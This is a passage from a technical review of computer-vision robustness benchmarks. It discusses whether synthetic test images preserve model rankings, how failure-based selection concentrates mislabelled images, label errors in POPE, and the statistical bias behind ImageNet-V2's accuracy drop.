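CLIP is the worst of the three on unchanged pictures and on average, but the best under strong changes. Some of its advantage may come from the filter, which uses CLIP and so tends to keep pictures that CLIP recognises. The filter can't explain why DeiT3-B overtakes ConvNeXt-T, since it uses neither model.

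A test that uses only one strength of generated weather can therefore rank models correctly for light snow and wrongly for a blizzard. It is unknown whether any of these rankings would hold for real weather. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated pictures with real weather photographs using only one classifier. Its accuracy was 70% in real snow and 63% in real fog (on 24 photographs), lower than on the generated pictures at any strength. They attribute the difference to other problems in the photographs, such as noise and partly hidden objects. Comparing the rankings of several classifiers on both sets would have been more useful.

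### Road debris seen from a drone

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, made that kind of comparison for drones (UAVs) that look for debris on roads. They had only 76 real test images, with 417 pieces of debris, so they used an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, to add debris to frames from real drone videos. A model and then a person rejected implausible results, and people drew a box around each piece of debris. The result was 200 synthetic images with 1,101 pieces, almost the same number per image as in the real set.

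They tested four existing systems that find objects from a written instruction, without retraining them. The main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed debris and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pieces found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of pieces missed.

| System | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False alarms per image, real | False alarms per image, synthetic |
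|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

Every system scored lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones, but their ranking was the same. The systems found about as much debris per image in both sets, so false alarms account for most of the drop in scores. Rex-Omni found slightly more debris in the synthetic images, and its F1 on them would have been about 0.48 if it had raised false alarms at the same rate as on the real images. Zhi and colleagues don't explain the extra false alarms. The generator may have left marks on the road that look like debris, or it may have added debris that nobody labeled.

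Zhi and colleagues redrew both sets at random 10,000 times to see how much the ranking depended on which images were in them. Gemini came first every time on both sets, with a clear lead over each of the other systems. Each of the three comparisons among the other systems was inconclusive on at least one set. The researchers also drew random subsets of 76 synthetic images, to match the size of the real set. Gemini came first in every subset, but the full ranking matched the one on the real set in only 71% of them.

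Four models are too few to show much about rank agreement. A random order would match the real one once in 24 times, but that figure overstates the evidence, because Gemini led by 0.2 on the real images and almost any sensible test would have put it first. A random order of the other three would match one time in six, and the real images don't establish their order anyway.

Zhi and colleagues' second experiment had the opposite result. They tested four detectors of vehicles and pedestrians on 1,610 real drone images and 446 synthetic ones. Scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

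| Detector | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 |

All four detectors scored higher on the synthetic images, and the one that was best on real images ranked last on the synthetic ones. Three of the six pairs changed order, as many as random shuffling would change on average. But the detectors' scores on real images were so close that choosing RF-DETR instead of Faster R-CNN would have lowered the real-image score by only 1.3 points.

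The synthetic images also showed different scenes from the real ones, including fires and illegal fishing, so the reversal may have little to do with the images being synthetic. Zhi and colleagues found fewer small objects in the synthetic images than in real images of the same kinds of scene, and this was true for all five kinds. They don't claim that this caused the reversal. The two experiments used different generators, tasks and models, so we can't tell from them which of these determines whether a ranking holds.

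### Synthetic tests that are harder than real ones

Generated pictures were much easier than photographs for classifiers trained on generated pictures, but the road debris results show that synthetic tests can also be harder. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, also found synthetic images harder, using a test called Common-O in which a model has to name the objects that appear in both of two images. About 45% of the 10,586 examples use photographs taken by the researchers, and the rest use scenes rendered in Unreal Engine.

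Models generally did worse on the rendered scenes. The gap was smaller for weaker models, probably because they had little accuracy to lose. Several scored below 5% overall, and the best reached only 35%. Ross and colleagues suggest that the renderings were harder because of unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control, or because they differed from the models' training data. The photographs mostly showed objects on simple backgrounds such as a blanket or a counter. The two halves differ in content as well as in origin, so the result doesn't show that rendering itself makes objects harder to recognise.

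### Choosing a model and approving one

Rank agreement is enough when a developer will use one of several models regardless and only has to choose which. Only the order near the top matters, and confusing two nearly equal models does little harm. Rankings on synthetic images tend to be more reliable when the models are similar. When Odunlami and colleagues trained many networks on pictures from the same generator, the networks' errors on generated pictures closely tracked their errors on photographs.

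A correct ranking isn't enough to decide whether a model is safe to use, because that depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a drone operator accepts at most one false alarm per image. Gemini and LocateAnything meet this limit on Zhi and colleagues' real images, but no system meets it on the synthetic ones, even though the order by F1 is identical. An operator who tested only on synthetic images would therefore reject two acceptable systems. The opposite mistake, accepting models that should be rejected, is more dangerous. If the operator of the vehicle detectors required an average precision of 25, all four would pass on the synthetic images and none on the real ones.

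Decisions about defences often need absolute scores as well as rankings. A developer who knows only that a defence improves robustness can't judge whether the improvement is worth a slower system or lower clean accuracy. Zhi and colleagues call a benchmark trustworthy if it leads to the same choice of model as real data, and they state that this doesn't imply equal scores or safe operation.

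## Wrong labels and noisy measurement in robustness benchmarks

Many of the real photographs that researchers use to check synthetic rankings have wrong labels, but researchers usually treat those labels as correct. A common way of choosing photographs for robustness tests makes wrong labels much more frequent.

### How choosing failures collects wrong labels

When most models score close to 100% on a test, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the images that current models get wrong. This procedure, a failure screen, is meant to select hard images, such as a goldfish photographed from an odd angle. But it also counts a model's correct answer as a failure when the image's label is wrong.

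Suppose an engineer has 1,000 photographs of road signs, 20 of them mislabelled. A classifier recognises 95% of the 980 correctly labelled signs, and its output matches only one of the 20 wrong labels. The engineer keeps the 68 apparent failures, 49 with correct labels and 19 with wrong ones, as a hard test set. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% in the original photographs to 28% in the new test set.

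In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use to test classifiers. Other researchers had already relabelled these images twice. For ReImageNet, Guo's main standard, people drew a box around each noticeable object and named its class. An original label counts as wrong if it isn't among the named classes. This is true of 11.1% of the labels, excluding the 2% of images with an unsure annotation. For ReaL, the other relabelling, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, and 15.7% of the original labels are wrong by that standard. The two relabellings differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images.

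Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images and simulated hundreds of screens. One of the strictest used 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels and kept only the images that all 66 got wrong. This left 1,892 of the 50,000 images (3.8%). Of these, 1,833 had a clear annotation, and 61% of those had a wrong label (69% according to ReaL).

A short calculation shows how this happens. Let π be the share of wrong labels among all N images, f the share of images that survive the screen, and c the share of mislabelled images that survive. There are πN mislabelled images, so cπN of them are among the fN survivors. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is therefore

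θ = πc / f.

A screen makes wrong labels more common whenever mislabelled images survive it more often than images in general (c > f). For the 66 classifiers, θ = 0.61, f = 0.0375 and π = 0.111, so about 21% of the mislabelled images survive (c = 0.21), compared with 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones ((1 − θ)f / (1 − π) = 0.016).

The table applies the same calculation to other screens that Guo tried on the validation images.

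| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Mislabelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 27.6% | 59% | 19% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% | 7% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

The strictest screen removes an image if even one of the 66 classifiers agrees with its label. Most mislabelled images drop out this way. A classifier can agree with a wrong label when, for example, the photograph contains something that looks like the labelled class. But correctly labelled images drop out much faster, because at least one classifier usually recognises the object.

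While 61% of the images have wrong labels, another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named a different one. Only 11% are hard in the intended sense, meaning that they show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could name.

Each time the share of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted curves to the 66 classifiers' screens and used them to predict the results for two other groups of models, including CLIP and similar image-text models. The predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average for each group. These tests used the same images, so they don't show that the curve holds for other collections.

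Strict screening resembles a method for finding label errors, except that a benchmark builder publishes the selected images as a test instead of sending them to annotators. Guo ranked the images by the 66 classifiers' average confidence in the given label and took the lowest-ranked ones, matching the number that had survived the screen. Of these, 58% were mislabelled, and 77% had also survived the screen.

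A screen based on today's models would probably start with a higher share of wrong labels than one based on older models. Among the images that AlexNet gets wrong, 18% have a wrong label, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

### Replaying the selection rule of ImageNet-D

ImageNet-D is a robustness benchmark of generated pictures, selected because four models failed to recognise them. Guo applied a four-model version of this rule to the ImageNet validation photographs. Of the photographs kept, 41.4% have a wrong label (third row of the table). The curve had predicted 41.5%.

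The share of wrong labels in ImageNet-D could differ greatly from 41.4%, because the replay used photographs with known label errors, while the builders started from generated pictures whose error rate may be very different. Suppose that the rule keeps 40% of mislabelled pictures and 7% of correctly labelled ones in both cases. If 2% of the generated pictures had wrong labels, about 10% of the resulting test set would be mislabelled. If the pictures often didn't match their prompts and 30% had wrong labels, the figure would be about 71%.

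The survival rates could differ too. If classifiers rarely misclassify correctly labelled generated pictures, very few of those pictures will survive the screen, and even a low error rate in the pool could leave many wrong labels in the test. Something like this happened on CIFAR-10, where people disagree with only 0.8% of the test labels. Guo's most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers rarely missed a correctly labelled image, and the strictest screens based on them kept between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. ImageNet-D also had a round of manual curation after the screen, which the replay leaves out.

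### Corrected labels on ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-Hard consists of images from ImageNet and several related datasets that a CLIP model misclassified in all of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its 10,980 images are ImageNet validation photographs, so researchers can check their published labels against the relabellings. Guo found that 32% of the 5,464 photographs with a clear annotation show none of the classes that the benchmark accepts as correct.

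Replaying the CLIP rule on the whole validation set gave a much higher figure, 53.6%. The difference isn't surprising, because the builders had accepted some additional answers from ReaL and removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. It confirms that a replay can poorly estimate the error rate in a finished benchmark.

Guo then rescored all 103 models on the full benchmark with corrected answers. The corrections for the ImageNet photographs came from ReImageNet. Most of the other images had no human relabelling, so Guo added a class when two AI judges agreed that the label was wrong and named the same class. The best model's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 55.5%.

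The ranking by accuracy changed little. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs kept their order. No model in the top ten moved more than one place.

But the corrections reversed a conclusion about robustness. The average effective robustness of 22 image-text models rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points, so they went from seeming less robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same accuracy to seeming more robust. The corrections also changed the ranking by effective robustness (Kendall's τ of only 0.51) much more than the ranking by accuracy.

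The reversal depends on combining two very different halves.

| Images | Source of the corrections | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | People and AI judges | −3.7 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | People | −12.5 | −8.4 |
| Other sources | AI judges | +6.5 | +14.7 |

Correcting the labels raised the image-text models' effective robustness in both halves but didn't change its sign in either. The overall sign depends on how many images the builders took from each source, so it is weak evidence of whether image-text models are robust. The larger increase also came from the half without human corrections. An image-text model helped propose the classes that the judges chose from, which could favour similar models, and the judges also make mistakes.

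Guo suggests, without testing it, that the selection rule may explain why image-text models gained more than others. The builders removed every image on which their CLIP model ever agreed with the label, so CLIP gets no credit for the wrong labels that remain, and models similar to it probably get little. An ordinary classifier can still agree with some of them and score points for naming an object that isn't there.

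The effect of label corrections on accuracy also depends on the scoring method. Guo's main method adds the correct classes but still accepts the original label. A stricter method accepts only classes that people found in the photograph. On the 4,767 matched photographs that contain an ImageNet class, strict scoring raised the best model's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those originally marked right. The much larger gain on the full benchmark therefore comes partly from accepting more answers.

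### ImageNet-A and the value of checking by hand

ImageNet-A shows that a benchmark can be built from model failures without being full of wrong labels. To build it, people picked out clear pictures of a single object from web photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. In Guo's study, a volunteer labelled 200 of the 7,500 images without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 that the volunteer could decide, 10% had wrong labels, about the same as for ImageNet as a whole.

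That estimate is uncertain because the volunteer marked the other 60 images as unclear. The error rate would be 7% if all of their labels were correct and 37% if all were wrong. The volunteer also missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a check on images with known answers. The AI judges found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer identified in ImageNet-A. Still, these results show no sign of the very high error rates that strict screens produced on the validation images.

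The selection rule for ImageNet-A also departs from Guo's curve. It limits the classifier's predictions to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When applied to validation photographs from those classes, the rule kept 2.3% of the images, and 24.1% of those had wrong labels, well below the predicted 60.4%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, it kept 6.9%, of which 28% had wrong labels, close to the curve. The restriction prevents the classifier from confusing an object with anything in the other 800 classes. This removes correctly labelled and mislabelled images from the selection at similar rates, so the rule keeps fewer images without raising the share that have wrong labels.

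24.1% is still well above the 6.5% of wrong labels among all validation photographs in those 200 classes, so hand selection is the most likely reason for the finished benchmark's lower error rate. The web photographs may also have had better labels to begin with.

Guo also showed that removing the wrong labels can still leave a hard test. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers failed on each of 5,735 validation images. On these, 36 models not used in the selection averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. According to both relabellings, 444 of the images show only the labelled class. The 36 models averaged 44% on these, compared with 79% on the whole validation set. But fewer than one in twelve of the screened images passed this check, so anyone building such a test needs to start with a much larger pool of images than the final test will contain.

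### Yes-or-no questions with wrong answers

Wrong labels changed the ranking of models much more on POPE, a benchmark for object hallucination. A vision-language model hallucinates an object when it reports one that isn't in the picture. In POPE, models answer whether a named object is present in each of 500 photographs. The answer key comes from MSCOCO, an existing dataset whose annotators tried to mark every object from 80 classes.

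Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked the labels. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. In one photograph, for example, the object labelled a motorcycle was a scooter. Of the "no" labels, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, usually because the annotators had overlooked something small, such as a person in the background. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The table shows the F1 scores of five of them.

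| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1, original | Rank, original | F1, corrected | Rank, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% | 2 | 94.1% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% | 4 | 91.1% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |

The original labels favoured models that often answer "yes". When a label wrongly marks an object as present, a model that answers "yes" gets credit for finding it, while a model that correctly answers "no" is counted as missing it. InternVL2.5-78B missed 254 of the 1,500 objects on the original labels but only about 78 after the corrections, so roughly 70% of its apparent misses were on questions with wrong or ambiguous labels.

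The label errors also hid false alarms. In the version of POPE that asks about randomly chosen absent objects, correcting the labels almost doubled the number of false alarms for most models. InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 to 111 and Ovis2-4B from 24 to 49, mainly because many "yes" answers that had been scored as correct were about objects that weren't there.

The ranks changed so much partly because the top twelve models had originally scored within 1.4 points of one another. Some of the change also came from removing ambiguous questions rather than correcting wrong ones. But the corrections spread the scores out and consistently helped models that answered "yes" less often, so their effect wasn't just noise among equally good models.

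Wrong labels, like the errors of automated judges, change a ranking mainly when they affect some models more than others. This helps explain why corrections reordered the models on POPE, where the effect depended on each model's tendency to answer "yes", but barely changed the order on ImageNet-Hard. A similar difference between groups of models may explain the change in effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard.

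### ImageNet-V2 and noisy estimates of difficulty

Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions from a correctly labeled benchmark if they measure some other property of its images imprecisely. The best-studied case is ImageNet-V2.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether a decade of work on the same test images had produced classifiers that did well only on those images. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Online workers saw a class name with a grid of 48 photographs and picked those that showed the class. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency, a measure of how clearly it shows the class.

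To make the new test about as hard as the old one, Recht and colleagues measured selection frequencies for some of the original images and chose ten new photographs per class with a matching distribution. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new ones did too. The matching seemed to work, since the average frequency was 73% for the new images and 71% for the old.

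Yet accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the old one, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues argued that overfitting to the old test was an unlikely explanation, because it should have made later models' gains smaller on the new images than on the old ones. They attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs, and built two more test sets from the same pool to support this explanation.

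| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

This was puzzling because the matched images were supposed to be as easy as the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributed much of the discrepancy to the small number of workers who judged each image.

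A made-up example shows how the bias arises. Suppose that 90% of workers would pick a clear photograph and 50% would pick an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of the original images are clear, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered them, but only 20% of the unfiltered Flickr photographs are. Ten workers judge each photograph, and Recht and colleagues match an original image that seven workers picked with a Flickr photograph that seven picked.

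A clear photograph has a 5.7% chance of getting exactly seven of ten votes, and an unclear one has an 11.7% chance. Among 1,000 original images, about 46 clear and 23 unclear ones get seven votes, and the true selection frequencies of these images average 76%. Among 1,000 Flickr photographs, about 11 clear and 94 unclear ones get seven votes, with a true average of 54%. The seven-vote images from both sources have a measured frequency of 70%, but the Flickr photographs are much harder. The bias comes from choosing images by their measured frequencies, although each measurement is unbiased.

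Engstrom and colleagues also worked out the size of the effect in a simple model. They assumed that the true frequencies of Flickr photographs follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β, and that those of the original images follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. With n workers per photograph, the matched set is then a mixture in which a share

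n / (n + α + β)

has the same distribution as the original images and the rest has the same distribution as the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is no better than the pool. Forty workers reduce this to 9%, but no finite number removes it.

Rechecking the same votes can't reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to matching coins. If someone flips 1,024 fair coins ten times each, about one will land heads every time. Those ten flips look the same as flips of a coin that always lands heads, so only new flips can show that the coin is fair.

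Engstrom and colleagues therefore asked 40 new workers about each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new photographs were harder after all. Both figures are well above the earlier ones, probably because the researchers accepted only workers with good records and paid them more. The workers didn't know which dataset an image came from, so the stricter selection and higher pay shouldn't have created the gap between the datasets.

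When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the ten original votes per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise contributed to it. The five votes they used for matching also overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the votes they held back.

### How much of the drop remained

Engstrom and colleagues estimated how much accuracy would drop if the ImageNet-V2 photographs were as hard as the original images. They measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 at every selection frequency, then averaged these accuracies, weighting each frequency by its share of the original images. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points.

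The adjustment again relies on noisy frequencies, so it has a smaller version of the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues corrected this in two ways. They used the jackknife, a standard method that estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time and measuring how the result changes. This reduced the estimated drop to 4.6 points. They also fitted a model of the true frequencies that included the random error from asking 40 people, which gave a drop of 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

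About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from a difference in difficulty that the matching should have removed. Some of the other 3.6 may have a similar cause. Some workers tend to pick many photographs and others few, which adds noise that Engstrom and colleagues didn't model. The original images had also passed two rounds of selection several years apart, while the new ones passed only the later round. If people's idea of a class had changed in between, the original images would have had to satisfy both standards. The 3.6 points could also include a real change in the photographs or some overfitting to the old test.

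Wrong labels probably don't explain much of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. Guo cites a human relabelling in which 11.9% of ImageNet-V2's labels were wrong. ReaL, which used a similar procedure, gives 15.7% for the original ImageNet images.

The correction also weakens one piece of evidence against overfitting. Before the correction, models gained 1.13 points on the new test for every point gained on the old one. After it, they gained 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. Newer models still don't show diminishing returns, but they no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older models when moved from the old test to the new one.

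It matters less for comparisons of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, like those of Taori and colleagues, because their baseline already includes any difference in difficulty that affects all models similarly.

Even if the new photographs are harder, one can still object that a robust classifier should handle them as well as people do. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) provide the evidence for this objection in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five members of the team trained themselves on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and labelled 1,000 photographs from each test set, mixed together at random. To score people and models fairly, the team reviewed the answers and accepted every class that was correct for a photograph.

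| Participant | Original images | ImageNet-V2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| Best model (trained on a billion extra images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.8 |

None of the five people lost more than a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while all the models lost between 5 and 8. High accuracy alone doesn't explain why people did better, because the least accurate person made more mistakes than the best model on the original images but fewer on ImageNet-V2. With 1,000 photographs per set, a person's true drop could be a point or two larger than the measured one, but probably not as large as the models' drops.

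The two findings are compatible. Engstrom and colleagues showed that biased selection made the new test harder, and Shankar and colleagues showed that the extra difficulty affects models much more than trained people. At least part of the 11.7-point drop therefore comes from harder images, but the drop is still relevant to robustness.

### Calibrated errors in satellite maps

Benchmark builders can also study label errors by adding them on purpose. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* for models that assign a class, such as burned or unburned land, to each pixel of a satellite or aerial image. They added errors to the training and validation labels but scored every model on clean test labels. Otherwise, a model that learned to reproduce the errors could have scored well on a test that contained them.

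They imitated four common faults in maps: labels that were misaligned with the image, too coarse, loosely outlined or missing some objects. To compare the faults fairly, they adjusted each one until the faulty maps had the same mean intersection over union with the clean maps. This measure divides, for each class, the area that both maps assign to it by the area that either map assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes. A perfect map scores 1, and the main experiments used labels that scored 0.70.

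The label errors hardly changed which models did best. Saif and colleagues compared nine encoders, the large networks that extract features from an image, on two main datasets. They ranked the encoders after training on clean labels and again after training on faulty ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 for burned land and 0.98 for French land cover, so a developer could have relied on the clean-label ranking to choose an encoder.

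The size of the drop was a poor way to pick the best encoder. On the burned-land images, an encoder with no pretraining lost the least, 8.5 points, but it started at 69.0. The encoder that scored best on clean labels started at 88.6 and lost 13.0, so it still finished about 15 points ahead.

Saif and colleagues tested four labelling faults on nine datasets and found that faults of equal measured severity did different amounts of damage. Misaligned labels did the least damage on all nine. Saif and colleagues note that an earlier study, which didn't equalise label quality, had found misalignment the most damaging. The share of wrong labels alone is therefore not enough to predict how much harm they will do.

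Saif and colleagues also tested whether artificial errors can substitute for real ones. For five datasets, they had both a careful reference map and a real, less accurate product, such as a land-cover map with 30-metre pixels. They trained models on the real product and on artificially coarsened labels. On four of the five datasets, labels from the real product reduced performance more than the artificially coarsened ones.

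The real labels did more damage than the artificial ones partly because they were lower in quality. Saif and colleagues compared each set of real labels with artificial labels at the nearer of two quality levels, 0.85 and 0.70. On Chesapeake, a set of aerial photographs, the real labels scored 0.571. Training on them lowered model performance by 21.4 points, compared with 12.1 for artificial labels at 0.70. When Saif and colleagues adjusted for the difference in quality, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. Low quality could also explain much of the gap for a set of cloud images whose real labels scored 0.331. It is a weaker explanation for DFC2020, a land-cover dataset whose real labels scored 0.675, close to the artificial labels' 0.70, but still did more damage.
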